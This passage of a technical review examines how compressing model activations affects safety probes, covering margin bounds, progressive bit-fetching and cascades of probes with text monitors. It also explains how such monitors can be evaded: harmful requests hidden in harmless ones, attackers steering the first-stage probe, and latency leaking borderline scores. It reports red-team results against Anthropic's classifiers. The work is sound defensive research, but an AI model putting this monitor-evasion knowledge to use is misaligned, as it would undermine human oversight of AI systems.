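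Rounding to 4 bits changed far more decisions on public benchmarks than on synthetic items like those in Laya's training data. On the synthetic items, 4% of margins were below 1 and rounding changed 4.3% of decisions. On 800 benchmark questions, 59% of margins were below 1 and rounding changed 21.4% of decisions. Small margins were about 15 times as common on the benchmarks, but changed decisions were only about five times as common, so the share of small margins can warn of more changes but can't precisely predict how many. A developer who tests only on examples like the training data could greatly underestimate how often rounding will change decisions on live traffic.

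Khan and Tiwari tested mostly one model design, which scored only 37% on the benchmark questions. Language models wrote the labels for the synthetic items, but the flip counts don't depend on those labels.

### An unchanged verdict can still be wrong

Passing the margin test means only that compression did not change the verdict. If a probe confidently misses an attack, the margin is large, so the test passes and the probe will miss the attack on the compressed copy too.

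Large margins often go with correct answers. Averaged over several compression methods, compressing Laya flipped 1.7% of decisions on items the original model got right and 11.5% on items it got wrong. But flips can correct mistakes as well as cause them. Of the 171 benchmark answers that changed under 4-bit rounding, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and the rest were wrong both times.

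Compression can change many of a monitor's verdicts while barely changing its overall accuracy. In one case in *The Vulnerability Window*, compression changed 6.4% of a judge's decisions but changed its accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points. Besides measuring accuracy on labelled examples, a developer needs to compare individual verdicts from before and after compression to see which ones changed.

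The test also applies to each probe separately. *QuantiBias* (2026) suggests that wide margins explain why compressed models kept refusing openly harmful requests while their open-ended answers became more biased. Two probes that read the same compressed activation could likewise have very different flip rates.

### Other pooling rules and non-linear probes

The bounds so far apply to a linear probe on one activation. The table extends them to a 2,000-token exchange, with the same step of 0.1, weights of length 1 and fresh dither for every token. The last row is for a small neural network that reads a single token.

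| Probe | Margin needed in the worst case | Margin needed for a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 4.53 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 4.53 | 0.006 |
| Highest average over any 16 tokens | 4.53 | 0.08 |
| Maximum | 4.53 | 0.33 |
| Attention, token scores spanning 10 | 14 | 2.0 |
| Network with 64 hidden units | 36 | 2.4 |

Mean pooling reduces the required margin the most, because independent errors cancel across tokens as well as within each activation. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens. This holds only if the errors average to zero, since averaging doesn't remove a bias that every token shares. Averaging the activations before compressing them also loses the benefit, because the compressor then rounds only once and there are no separate token errors to cancel.

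Kramár and colleagues mention that some designs in use rely on exponential moving averages, which give more weight to recent tokens. The weights are fixed, so these averages fall between mean pooling and using a single token.

With maximum pooling, the score changes by no more than the largest error on any token. An unflagged exchange keeps its verdict only if all 2,000 tokens stay below the threshold, so the margin must account for the chance of a large error on any of them. This raises the required margin only from 0.27 to 0.33, because the probability of an error falls quickly as its size grows. Random errors tend to raise the maximum, so they add more flags than they remove.

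Attention pooling weakens the test much more, because errors change both the token scores and the weights on them. If no token score moves by more than ε and no input to the softmax that sets the weights moves by more than η, then

change in the pooled score ≤ ε + R × tanh(η/2)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest token scores. The second term is the problem. When token scores differ widely, moving a little weight from one token to another can change the result a lot. A longer attention vector also increases η, and so the margin required.

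For a small neural network, one can track the largest possible error from layer to layer. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to prove that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can't change a network's decisions. At each layer, the method multiplies the incoming errors by the absolute values of the weights and adds the layer's own rounding error. The ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases an error. Rounding can't change the decision if the output differs from the threshold by more than the largest possible final error.

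This method works well for tiny errors. A network that reads Roman numerals, for example, cleared its threshold by 57 times the bound. Compressed activations start with far larger errors, and the method takes absolute values, which assumes that none of the errors cancel. In the example with 64 hidden units, each unit's input could move by 4.53. If the output weights are equal in size and form a vector of length 1, the output could move by 36. The required margin falls to 2.4 if we apply Hoeffding's inequality to the first layer, which is linear before the ReLU, and the worst-case rule after it. More layers would loosen the bound further, so comparing verdicts directly is likely to be more useful for a deep network.

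### When the compressor knows the alert rule

A compressor that is given the rule in advance can use the margin to decide how much error to allow. *Alert-Preserving Lossy Compression of Monitoring Time Series* (Serykh, 2026) applies this to server measurements, with alerts from Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system. A typical rule raises an alert if a server's average load over five minutes stays above 2 for ten minutes.

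If the average over one window is 1.6, every measurement in that window can be wrong by up to 0.4 without lifting the average above 2. The same holds for a minimum or maximum. For a sum, the compressor divides the margin by the number of measurements to get the error limit for each one. Each measurement usually belongs to several overlapping windows, so the compressor uses the smallest of their limits.

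Only errors towards the threshold can change a verdict. If every window containing a measurement is below the threshold, the stored value can be too low by any amount. Serykh's compressor therefore limits the error in only one direction where it can, and repeats the previous stored value while the error stays within the limits, which takes very few bits. Together, the one-sided limits and the repeated values reduced the file size by a factor of about 2.4, while either one alone saved much less. After compressing, the compressor decodes its own output, checks every rule again and repairs any alert that changed.

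Serykh tested this on 13 real series covering 7 and 30 days. No alerts fired at the original thresholds, and every lossy method then needed less than 0.1 bits per value. For a harder test, Serykh moved the thresholds to the median or 95th percentile of each rule's values. The compressor preserved all 9,055 alerts using about 1.0–1.5 bits per value, compared with about 25 bits for lossless compression. Using the best single error limit for a whole series took 4 to 6.5 times as much space as the new method, even though Serykh had tuned that limit on the same data.

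Serykh also found that the worst-case limits were stricter than necessary because errors mostly cancel out in an average. Starting with limits 1,024 times as large and tightening them only where an alert changed saved another 4–20%.

These series contain one number per moment, so they resemble a probe's token scores more than whole activations. The final check is still easy to apply to activations. A service that already has a probe can score both the original and the restored activation, and store a small correction whenever the verdicts differ.

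The savings depend on knowing the alert rules in advance, because the compressor discards details that no current rule needs. To protect future rules, Serykh offers an optional limit on the error in every value. With this limit, the large savings disappear, though preserving the known alerts changes the file size by at most 2% compared with using the limit alone. A developer who stores activations for probes that don't exist yet faces the same trade-off.

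## Sending more bits only for doubtful cases

At a fixed compression rate, every exchange gets as many bits as the cases closest to the threshold need, although most exchanges score far from it. A progressive code avoids this by putting a coarse copy of the activation in its first bits and refinements in later ones, so a monitor can stop reading once the score is far enough from the threshold. Compression doesn't depend on the probe or its threshold, because the monitor sets how many bits to fetch when it reads.

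### Reading until the verdict is safe

Suppose the service keeps activations near its accelerators and the monitor runs elsewhere. The procedure is:

1. The compressor encodes every value from coarse to fine. It stores the first bits of all the values together, then the second bits, and so on.
2. The monitor fetches the first 2 bits of every value.
3. It computes the score from this coarse copy, and the largest error in the score that 2 bits per value allow.
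4. If the score is further from the threshold than that error, the monitor records the verdict and stops.
5. Otherwise it fetches more bits and repeats steps 3 and 4.

Once the monitor has all the bits, it outputs the resulting verdict. If the score is still very close to the threshold, only a different monitor can provide more information.

Each bit of the code records which half of the current interval contains the value, and the reader uses the midpoint of that half as the estimate. For a value of 0.3 in a range from −1 to 1, the first bit narrows the interval to between 0 and 1, giving an estimate of 0.5. The second bit narrows it to between 0 and 0.5, giving an estimate of 0.25.

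| Bits read | Interval | Restored value | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1010 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |

Each additional bit halves the step size, which also halves the largest possible error. The actual error can still grow, as it does here with the third bit.

The 4-bit code begins with the 2-bit code, so the monitor never fetches the same bits twice. Ordinary rounding doesn't produce codes that nest this way. If the largest value is m, the quantizer described earlier has a step of m at 2 bits and m/7 at 4 bits, so a monitor that needed the 4-bit version would have to fetch all four bits.

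Random dither still works with a progressive code. The compressor adds one random number to each value, drawn from a range as wide as the coarsest step. The finer steps divide that range evenly, so the error is uniformly distributed at every precision. Each early stop carries a small risk of changing the verdict. If the monitor tests at 2 bits and again at 4, and that risk is at most one in a million each time, the total risk is at most two in a million.

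### How much data moves

Suppose 2 bits per value settle 90% of exchanges. The other 10% need 2 more bits, and 1% of all exchanges need the remaining 12. The average is then

2 + (0.10 × 2) + (0.01 × 12) = 2.32 bits per value

instead of 16. For one layer of the running example, a million exchanges would require moving about 4.8 TB instead of 32.8 TB. At the internet price given earlier, that lowers the bill from about $2,700 to $400. Within one AWS region the transfer is free anyway, so the only gain would be speed.

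These percentages are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Doubtful after 2 bits | Doubtful after 4 bits | Average bits per value | Data moved per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.32 | 4.8 TB |
| 50% | 5% | 3.6 | 7.4 TB |
| 50% | 50% | 9 | 18.4 TB |

If half the exchanges are doubtful at first, the method still saves a lot when 4 bits are enough to settle most of them, but it saves less than half when 4 bits settle none.

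The pooling rule strongly affects how many exchanges are doubtful. The next table uses the bell-curve example from the previous section, with a 1% false-positive rate and the one-in-a-million bound. It assumes rotated activations with a root-mean-square value of 1 and a largest value of 3.7. With room left for the dither, the step is about 2.5 at 2 bits and 0.62 at 4 bits. Harmless scores have the same spread under every rule so that the rules can be compared.

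| Probe | Doubtful after 2 bits | Doubtful after 4 bits | Average bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over 2,000 tokens | 0.8% | 0.2% | 2.04 |
| Highest average over any 16 tokens | 39% | 3% | 3.2 |
| Last token | Almost 100% | 25% | 7.0 |

For the last-token probe, 2 bits are almost useless. Starting with 4 bits and then going to 8 and 16 would lower its average to about 5 bits. But this probe needs only one activation per exchange, and a mean-pooled linear probe needs only one averaged vector, so neither requires much data transfer. The 16-token probe needs every token, and a progressive code would cut its transfer by about 80%.

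The monitor could save more by choosing which tokens, as well as which exchanges, get extra bits. It needs them only for stretches of text whose average score might still be above the threshold. If one stretch is certainly above the threshold, the monitor flags the exchange and can ignore the rest.

### When coding in stages wastes no bits

The best 2-bit description of some data isn't necessarily a good start for the best 4-bit description, so coding in stages could waste bits. Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, worked out when it doesn't. Their standard of comparison is the smallest number of bits per value that achieves a given average error when the compressor encodes a very long block of values together. For independent values from a bell curve with variance σ², and a mean squared error of D, that minimum is

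R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

With a variance of 1, reaching an error of 1/16 takes 2 bits and reaching 1/256 takes 4. A compressor that has already reached 1/16 needs

½ log₂((1/16) / (1/256)) = 2

more bits to reach 1/256. The total is 4 either way, so stopping halfway costs nothing.

Equitz and Cover prove that this works if and only if the best coarse description can be produced from the best fine one without looking at the original data again. The condition holds for Gaussian (bell-curve) data under squared error, and for Laplacian data, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, under absolute error.

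Sending a coarse description first and refining it later can fall short of the best possible compression, even for very simple data. In one counterexample, each value is 1, 2 or 3, with 2 being rare, and the compressor minimizes the absolute error. At some error levels, the best fine description uses only 1 and 3, while the best coarse description uses all three values, so no rule for deriving the coarse description from the fine one gives the best result.

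*All sources are nearly successively refinable* (Lastras and Berger, 2001) shows that a staged code can stay within half a bit per value of the minimum at every stopping point, for independent values from any one distribution under squared error. An extra half bit would still matter here, since adding it to 2.32 bits per value increases the transfer by 22%.

### Why real codes do worse

Activations don't meet the conditions of the Gaussian result. Their values are correlated, and a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Even model weights, which researchers have studied more closely in this context, fit a bell curve only roughly. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti, 2026) reports that language model weights have heavier tails than a Gaussian. *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* (Isik, Weissman and No, 2022)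 reports that a Laplacian distribution fits the weights of several pretrained networks better than a Gaussian does. Rotation helps, and Babaoglu and colleagues use it to bring weights closer to a bell curve before compressing them.

Correlation alone doesn't necessarily mean that staging requires extra bits. Babaoglu and colleagues prove that staging still requires no extra bits for Gaussian weights when the error in each weight is measured by its effect on the layer's output, even though this measure means the errors must be considered together. By the same mathematics, the result should extend to Gaussian activations when the error is measured by its effect on a fixed set of linear probes.

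A bigger obstacle is that the theory assumes very long blocks, whereas practical compressors usually round one value at a time. Equitz and Cover show that staging can then fail even for normally distributed values. The best 1-bit code records only the sign, and the best 2-bit code refines it by adding boundaries at ±0.98 standard deviations. But the best 3-bit code doesn't refine the 2-bit one, because its boundaries are at 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75, which don't include ±0.98.

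Rounding each value separately also loses accuracy, even when all the bits are sent at once. On normally distributed data, the best 2-bit code of this kind has a mean squared error of about 12% of the variance, compared with a theoretical minimum of 6%.

Codes that handle several values together can recover part of this loss. Babaoglu and colleagues compress weights in groups of eight, describing each group as a sum of vectors from several learned lists. They train the lists so that the sum of the first few vectors is a good approximation, so a user can lower the precision by dropping the later ones. Finding good vectors takes more computation than rounding. This extra computation is easier to justify for weights, which need compressing only once, than for activations, which must be compressed for every token.

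### Storage, delay and other probes

Progressive reading reduces transfer more than storage, because the service must keep the later bits until the monitor reaches a verdict. At Goodfire's collection speed, one layer of the example model produces 229 MB per second. The service therefore needs a buffer of about 2.3 GB if verdicts arrive within ten seconds, or almost 20 TB if the monitor runs once a day. Once a verdict is final, the service can delete any unfetched bits, but a probe written later would then have only 2 bits per value for most exchanges.

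Instead of storing the last 12 bits of each value, the service could run the model again on the 1% of exchanges that remain doubtful. It would then store only 4 bits per value, or 8.2 TB per million exchanges, and the reruns would cost less than $8 at the earlier price. Small numerical differences between runs could still change a verdict very close to the threshold.

Each extra request for bits also adds a delay. If a round trip takes 50 ms, an exchange that needs all 16 bits takes 100 ms longer to check than one that needs only 2. This hardly matters for an overnight review. But if the service holds back its reply until the monitor finishes, a user might infer from the delay that an exchange scored close to the threshold. An attacker could also send many borderline messages to increase the amount of data transferred.

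Several probes can share the same stored bits, but they give doubtful results on different exchanges. Suppose ten probes each have the 10% and 1% rates from the first example, and their doubtful cases are independent. At least one probe then gives a doubtful result on about 65% of exchanges after 2 bits and 9.6% after 4 bits. The average rises from 2.32 to 4.45 bits per value, or 9.1 TB per million exchanges. Probes for related kinds of harm would probably have more doubtful cases in common, which would lower the average.

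### Progressive reading in the KV cache

Two recent systems use similar ideas to speed up or shrink the KV cache. Both show how this kind of reading works in practice, though neither monitors safety.

READKV, which Bhandari, Gretta and colleagues (2026) present in *Read What Matters*, stores the cache in a progressive code with up to 8 bits per value. For each new token, the model compares a query with the stored keys to get the attention weights, then averages the stored value vectors using those weights. READKV reads just part of the code each time:

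1. It estimates how much an error in each key coordinate would matter, which depends on the size of the query in that coordinate.
2. It gives one bit at a time to whichever coordinate would benefit most, until it has used up a fixed budget.
3. It computes the attention weights from these approximate keys.
4. It divides a second budget among the value vectors in the same way, giving more bits to tokens with more attention.

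A linear probe could use the same method with its weights in place of the query, reading more bits where the weights are large. Rotation makes the weights more similar in size, which reduces the benefit but doesn't remove it. If the rotated weights follow a bell curve, the ideal allocation of bits would save up to about 0.9 bits per value for the same error in the score.

Bhandari and colleagues tested six language models on web text. The table shows how much perplexity rose compared with an uncompressed cache.

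| Bits stored | Bits read on average | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.2–0.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.3–3.4% |
| 8 | 2 | 2.9–11.2% |

Storing more bits than the model reads clearly helped, because the model could select which ones to read. At 2 bits, the results ranged from 3–4% on the three Qwen models to 6–11% on the other three. READKV reads to a fixed budget and has no stopping rule, so an unusually difficult query doesn't get more bits.

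On an Nvidia A10G with 8,192 tokens in the cache, a restricted version of READKV read 84% less data from memory for one layer of attention but took 0.093 ms, compared with 0.051 ms for an uncompressed cache. It was slower because choosing and unpacking the bits took more time than the smaller reads saved. It was still 39% faster than TurboQuant, the other compressed cache in the test. A monitor that fetches activations over a network would probably benefit more from smaller reads, since networks are far slower than an accelerator's memory.

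Extra precision is also more useful in the KV cache than in a monitoring archive. The model rereads each cached entry for every new token, so the work of writing the extra bits is spread over many reads. A monitor may read an archived activation only once or not at all.

### Error bounds with a fallback

Calver (2026), in *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention*, comes closer to the stopping rule. The system keeps 8-bit keys and 4-bit values in the accelerator's memory and the 16-bit originals in the host's memory. While the model runs, it calculates a limit on the error in each attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer). It can respond to a doubtful result in four ways, in increasing order of cost:

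1. Fetch the original keys for more blocks of 16 tokens.
2. Fetch the original values for blocks that could add a large error.
3. Recompute one head from the originals, if rounding may have changed which block gets the most attention.
4. Recompute every head in the layer from the originals.

Calver tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. In 64,000-token texts, the model found 66% of hidden facts with an uncompressed cache, 5% with the compressed cache alone, and 66% with the compressed cache plus the checks and fallbacks. The system recomputed a head in only 1.2% of cases on book text and 2.2% on the retrieval test. Those figures understate how often it used the originals, because it also routinely fetches the original keys for the most important blocks.

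At 64,000 tokens, each step of the prototype took 260 ms, compared with 63 ms for an uncompressed cache. The prototype also uses more memory in total, because it keeps the originals as well as a compressed copy 56% of their size. A progressive code would avoid most of this duplication, since the coarse copy would be part of the full one.

Limiting the error at each step didn't guarantee accurate answers either. On a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks with 8,000-token texts, accuracy fell from 90.8% to 83.9%, although the estimated errors stayed within the chosen tolerance. Calver attributes the drop to small errors in the 4-bit values that build up across layers and generated tokens. Using 16-bit values recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. A linear probe that reads a stored activation doesn't have this problem.

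## Passing doubtful cases to a costlier monitor

With a progressive code, a monitor fetches more bits of an activation when the first few leave the verdict uncertain. A cascade similarly uses more computation when a case is uncertain. A monitor that takes almost no compute, usually a probe, checks every exchange. It passes only the uncertain ones to a monitor that takes more compute, usually a language model that reads the text.

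The second monitor in a cascade works differently from the probe and may disagree with it even when the probe's score is far from the threshold. No bound on the probe's error can rule this out. In a progressive code, by contrast, extra bits only bring the score closer to the one the probe would give the full activation, so a service can calculate when more bits can no longer change the decision.

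### What a cascade costs

Two studies from Anthropic cover most of the economics. In the first, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the average cost per exchange as

C = C₁ + f × C₂

C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running the first and second monitors on one exchange, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first monitor passes on. The formula leaves out harmful exchanges because they are a negligible share of real traffic.

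The second study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), includes a cascade of two language models. The first model cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second model's cost, C₂, is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first model accounts for 77% of it. Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore save little, while replacing the first model with a probe would remove most of the cost.

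In the running example, an 8-billion-parameter text monitor that reads every exchange costs about $88 per million exchanges at the median rental price given earlier. A linear probe costs about a hundredth of a cent for the same million. If the probe passes 5.5% of exchanges to the text monitor, the cascade costs about $5 per million.

$88 is already a small sum, so a developer might prefer to spend the saving on a better second monitor. For the same $88, a model with about 145 billion parameters could read the 5.5% that the probe passes on. McKenzie and colleagues also suggest spending the saving on larger models or human review.

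### What happens to cases the probe misses

If the probe passes on only the exchanges it flags, the second monitor can't catch harmful exchanges that score below the probe's threshold. For example, if the probe passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the second monitor catches 90% of those, the two together catch 85.5%. A perfect second monitor would raise this only to 95%.

A bad first stage can therefore make a good second stage nearly useless. For example, a cascade built on the mean-pooled probe that missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts could catch at most the other 1%.

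The usual remedy is to lower the probe's threshold and accept more false alarms. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve shifted up by 2.15. This reproduces McKenzie and colleagues' result of 43% caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The other rows are what the curves predict, not measurements:

| Harmless exchanges passed on | Harmful exchanges passed on | Cost of an 8-billion-parameter second stage, per million exchanges |
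|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | $0.90 |
| 5% | 69% | $4 |
| 10% | 81% | $9 |
| 20% | 90% | $18 |
| 40% | 97% | $35 |

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false-positive rate of 20–40% could be reasonable when a flag only triggers a further automatic check. At a 1% false-positive rate, even their best text monitor caught only 55% of high-stakes cases, so they consider neither kind of monitor good enough to be the sole basis for acting directly on users.

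Attackers make the problem worse. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker can get the first stage to score a prompt as clearly harmless, the stronger model never checks it. This may not be hard, since McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe gave lower scores to harmful requests placed inside harmless ones, such as a request for a Barcelona itinerary that ended by asking how to harass people in the street.

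A service can catch some of the cases its probe misses by also passing on a random sample of what the probe didn't flag. OpenAI does this in the monitoring system for AI agents that it described on 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes screen the activity first, and a reviewer model receives whatever they flag plus a random 5% of the rest.

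The sample gives each missed exchange a 5% chance of review. If an attacker makes 50 attempts that the probe misses, there is a 92% chance that at least one is reviewed. The sample also helps estimate how many harmful exchanges the probe misses. If it contains three, the probe has probably missed about 60 in total. However, if the probe flags 5.5% of traffic, adding a 5% sample of the rest nearly doubles the number of exchanges the second monitor must read.

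OpenAI skips the probes for reinforcement-learning runs on its most advanced models and for its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and sends this activity straight to the reviewer model. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag too much of this activity to be a useful filter.

### Choosing which exchanges to pass on

The simplest rule sends everything that scores above a single threshold to the second monitor, which makes the final decision. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this rule.

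Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for their Gemini probes. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. In live traffic the upper threshold probably avoids few calls to the language model, because few prompts score that high. It lets the service act immediately on the clearest cases, but the language model cannot correct any false alarms among them.

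McKenzie and colleagues pass the exchanges closest to the probe's median score to the costlier monitor and average the two monitors' scores for them. This rule worked best in their tests, where half of the examples were high-stakes and the median fell between the two groups. In real traffic, where harm is rare, the median exchange is an ordinary harmless one, so the rule would send the second monitor the wrong cases. They advise against using it in deployment.

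With that rule, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well when it read 40% of the examples as when it read all of them. For the text monitors that outperformed the probe, the cascade typically reached the same performance with a third to a half of the computation. This saving is much smaller than the million-fold difference between a probe and a text monitor, because the second stage still accounts for nearly all the computation.

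Kramár and colleagues report larger savings. When their probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, the combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone. They also report that a cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The two results probably come from different settings, since running Flash on 8% of prompts of equal length would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the savings are better established than the improvement in accuracy.

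A more expensive second monitor wasn't always better. In the same tests, Flash gave better results than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

### Why two monitors can beat the better one

A cascade can be more accurate than its best member if the two monitors make different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues' results show large differences between their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

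| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *Attacks missed* | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests hidden in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| *False alarms* | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
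| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The probe was better at finding known jailbreaks and requests hidden in long prompts, while Flash was better at disguised requests and conversations that turned harmful. The weighted error over all test sets was 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash. Another version of the probe had a weighted error of 2.50%, also higher than Flash's, although Kramár and colleagues write that it outperformed every language model.

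Cunningham, Peng and colleagues sometimes found a small improvement even without combining the scores. The first monitor often gave low scores to harmless exchanges that the large model would have wrongly flagged, so those exchanges never reached the large model. They caution that this gain may disappear if attackers can reliably get past the first monitor.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested directly whether probes and text classifiers make different errors. Scores from a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than scores from two text classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with the better text classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for these averages using the test data, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe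 and classifier.

A weak text monitor can help too. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned model with only 1 billion parameters did worse than the probe when each was used alone, but the cascade of the two did better than either. A model of the same size that was prompted rather than fine-tuned made the results much worse, so developers need to test each pairing.

### Training a probe for the first stage

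A first-stage probe has to work on traffic unlike its training data, since anything it misses is lost. Real examples of harm are often scarce, so McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs on about 8,000 synthetic messages:

1. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for pairs of similar situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes.
2. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in those situations might send, in four languages and with different tones and lengths.
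3. It rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones.
4. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort from giveaway words such as "minor".

The researchers tested the probe on six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to misuse a model. Its average AUROC was 0.916. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to classify the same texts, did better, though the paper gives its average as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. The probe did worse than almost all the text monitors on the mental-health data, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

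GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data, so these scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. Humans who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probe noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

A probe's performance also depends on its design. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared ways of reusing what Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had already computed. A mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. A probe that took the highest value of a moving average did about as well as a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. A retrained copy of the model's final layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that used about 25% as much compute as the main model.

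The moving-average probe and the retrained layer each cut the cost by more than a factor of ten when used as the first stage of a cascade, with little loss of performance. The exact savings are uncertain because Anthropic does not disclose its model sizes and used illustrative costs for both methods.

Kramár and colleagues found that choosing a better probe design reduced errors more than 13 times as much as choosing the best of 100 random starting points for the same design. They also had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, try about 2,500 designs. The final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, about the same as their own probe.

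Training gets harder when a probe has to score a reply as the model writes it. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless question, but only one later turns harmful. The label covers the whole exchange, so ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this in two steps. They average the token scores over a window of 16 tokens, then weight the training error at each position by

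weight at position t ∝ exp(average score at t)

Positions with low scores count very little, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score without penalty. A confident high score anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, because a single flag would cut off the reply. Each step helped on its own, and combining them worked best.

Their probe reads every layer of the model, and it performed worse when it read fewer. With all layers, it missed about 1.4% of a set of earlier attacks. In the running example, reading all 80 layers takes about 1.3 million operations per token, which is 1/107,000 of the model's own computation. This is practical if the probe reads the activations in place, since exporting every layer would add far more overhead.

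### Adding terms to the probe itself

Both stages of a cascade can also be parts of one probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, propose truncated polynomial classifiers, which begin with a linear probe and add more complex terms only if the result is uncertain. The second-order term uses products of pairs of activation values:

s = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

The third-order term uses products of three values, and so on. With 8,192 values, the pairs alone would need 67 million weights. The method reduces this by finding a small number of directions u and giving each a coefficient λ, so that the term of order k becomes

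Σ λ (u·x)ᵏ

Training starts with the linear probe, then keeps its weights fixed while fitting the second-order term to improve the result. The third-order term is added the same way, so the probe is a usable classifier even when cut off after an earlier term. At run time, the probe converts its score to a probability after each term and stops if the probability is close enough to 0 or 1.

For example, suppose x₁ measures whether the topic is dangerous and x₂ measures whether the user wants instructions. The linear score is −1 + 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂, the second-order term is 2x₁x₂, and the probe stops if the probability is below 0.3 or above 0.7. If both values are 0, the linear score gives a probability of 0.27 and the probe stops. If both are 1, the linear score gives 0.55, which is between the thresholds, so the probe adds the second-order term. This raises the probability to 0.90, and the probe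 flags the prompt.

Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a public dataset with about 87,000 training examples, using four models with up to 30 billion parameters. The method matched or beat small neural networks of the same size. For some models and kinds of harm, it was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe. Stopping early gave about the same accuracy as computing every term and used only slightly more weights on average than a linear probe.

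However, stopping early saves very little computation in absolute terms. These classifiers use one averaged activation per exchange. In the running example, a term with 64 directions takes about a million operations, compared with 32 trillion for the 8-billion-parameter text monitor. A developer could compute every term for every exchange with very little computation, so the main benefit is better accuracy. The extra terms also can't recover evidence that averaging has diluted, because they all use the same average. Oldfield and colleagues suggest that a text monitor could be the final stage.

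### Anthropic's production cascade

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the most complete test of a cascade on real traffic. They trained their classifiers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content.

In the production version, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores each exchange during generation. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines their raw scores:

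final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The second monitor therefore can't simply overrule the first. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.85.

Anthropic ran this system on production traffic throughout December 2025 in a trial that didn't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the costlier monitor, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic also paid people to attack this system and three earlier ones. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

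| System | Relative computation | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cascade with a probe needed about an eighth as much computation as the cascade of two language models. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the probe cascade used about 1% of the main model's computation, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's first published classifiers. Cascading accounted for only part of the reduction. Between the second and third rows, computation fell by a factor of 5.4, but a newer and more efficient second-stage classifier alone accounted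 for a factor of three.

The evidence that the final system is also harder to break is weaker. At the discovery rate for the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one in the final system could easily be luck. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a single method that worked for all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme found such a method for the cascade of two language models either, but experts outside it later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

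### When false alarms reach people

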